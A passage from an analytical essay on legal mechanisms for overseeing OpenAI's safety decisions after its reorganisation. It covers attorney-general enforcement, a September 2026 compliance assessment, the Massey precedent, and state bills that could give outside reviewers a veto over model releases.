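Delaware's position depends more on the Attorney General's ordinary authority over nonprofits. Jennings made her decision not to object conditional on OpenAI's commitments, and Fried and Reiter infer that she could act against the new structure if OpenAI broke them. But a court might well refuse to take the drastic step of undoing the reorganisation years later, after investors had put in billions. A narrower case against the Foundation's directors is more realistic. Not For Private Gain argues that either state could intervene if those directors left company directors in place who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

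It is uncertain whether the attorneys general would enforce the terms. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the terms effectively. Both attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and a dispute over a model might depend on technical evidence that the company controls. The threat of a lawsuit did change OpenAI's plan in 2025, but OpenAI then needed their cooperation to complete a transaction, and it needs much less from them now.

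### The September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain's September report assesses 20 commitments. It rates five as met, including the Foundation's control of the board and the committee's authority to halt releases. It presumes that OpenAI has met another eight, mostly because nothing public suggests otherwise. Two were not yet due. The other five are in doubt to varying degrees, and the report labels three of them "potentially noncompliant": considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors.

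The authors are long-standing critics of the reorganisation, and some of their inferences go further than the evidence. The Hugging Face incident shows poor judgment about risk, but directors and staff can make bad safety decisions for reasons other than profit. The complaint about staffing is stronger. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". The nonprofit can supervise safety without a research laboratory, but Taylor's answer did not mention that supervisory role, which the attorneys general had fought to keep with the nonprofit.

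OpenAI had given its own account of the summer shortly before, in *Path to Astra*. It maintained that it had delayed the model, strengthened its safeguards and reduced the risk enough for release. This is a defense of the company's engineering and does not answer the questions about the committee. The annual report on the mission would be the natural place to answer them.

### Vetoes imposed by law

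Every arrangement so far depends on a company agreeing to it, even if a state official pressed for it. A legislature could instead make it illegal to release certain models without an outsider's approval. Directors could not object that such a law delegates their power, because they never had the power to break the law.

The leading Delaware case is *Massey* (2011), which followed an explosion that killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia. Stockholders accused the directors of letting managers put profit ahead of mine safety law. Strine declined to block the company's sale to a competitor, but he thought the claims against the directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. He reasoned that a Delaware corporation may pursue only lawful business by lawful means. Directors who knowingly break the law are therefore disloyal, even if they expect the company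 to profit.

This makes a statutory veto very different from a contractual one. Directors may decide in good faith to break a contract and pay the damages. If a statute required the review panel's consent, they could not choose to violate it and pay a $10 million fine to keep $2 billion in quarterly revenue. A developer with that much at stake would probably still argue in court that the statute was unconstitutional or did not cover its model.

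A bill can give outside experts a role in AI safety without giving them a veto. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Certification was voluntary and this version included no power to block a release, so a developer that failed to get certified could have released the model anyway and accepted the greater legal risk.

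Illinois's SB 315 may contain a binding veto, but its final text still needs to be checked. The bill would have to make a release unlawful until somebody approved it, or let an official or a court forbid it. A duty to publish a safety plan, report incidents or hire an auditor would not be enough.

California's SB 53, which is already law, offers a partial substitute. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties if it violates its own. A developer could write into that framework a requirement for the review panel's consent. Releasing a model over the panel's refusal would then violate a statute as well as a promise, and *Massey* would apply to directors who did it knowingly. But the company writes the framework and can amend it. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version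 and its reasons, so the board could remove the panel and release the model the next day, before disclosing the change.
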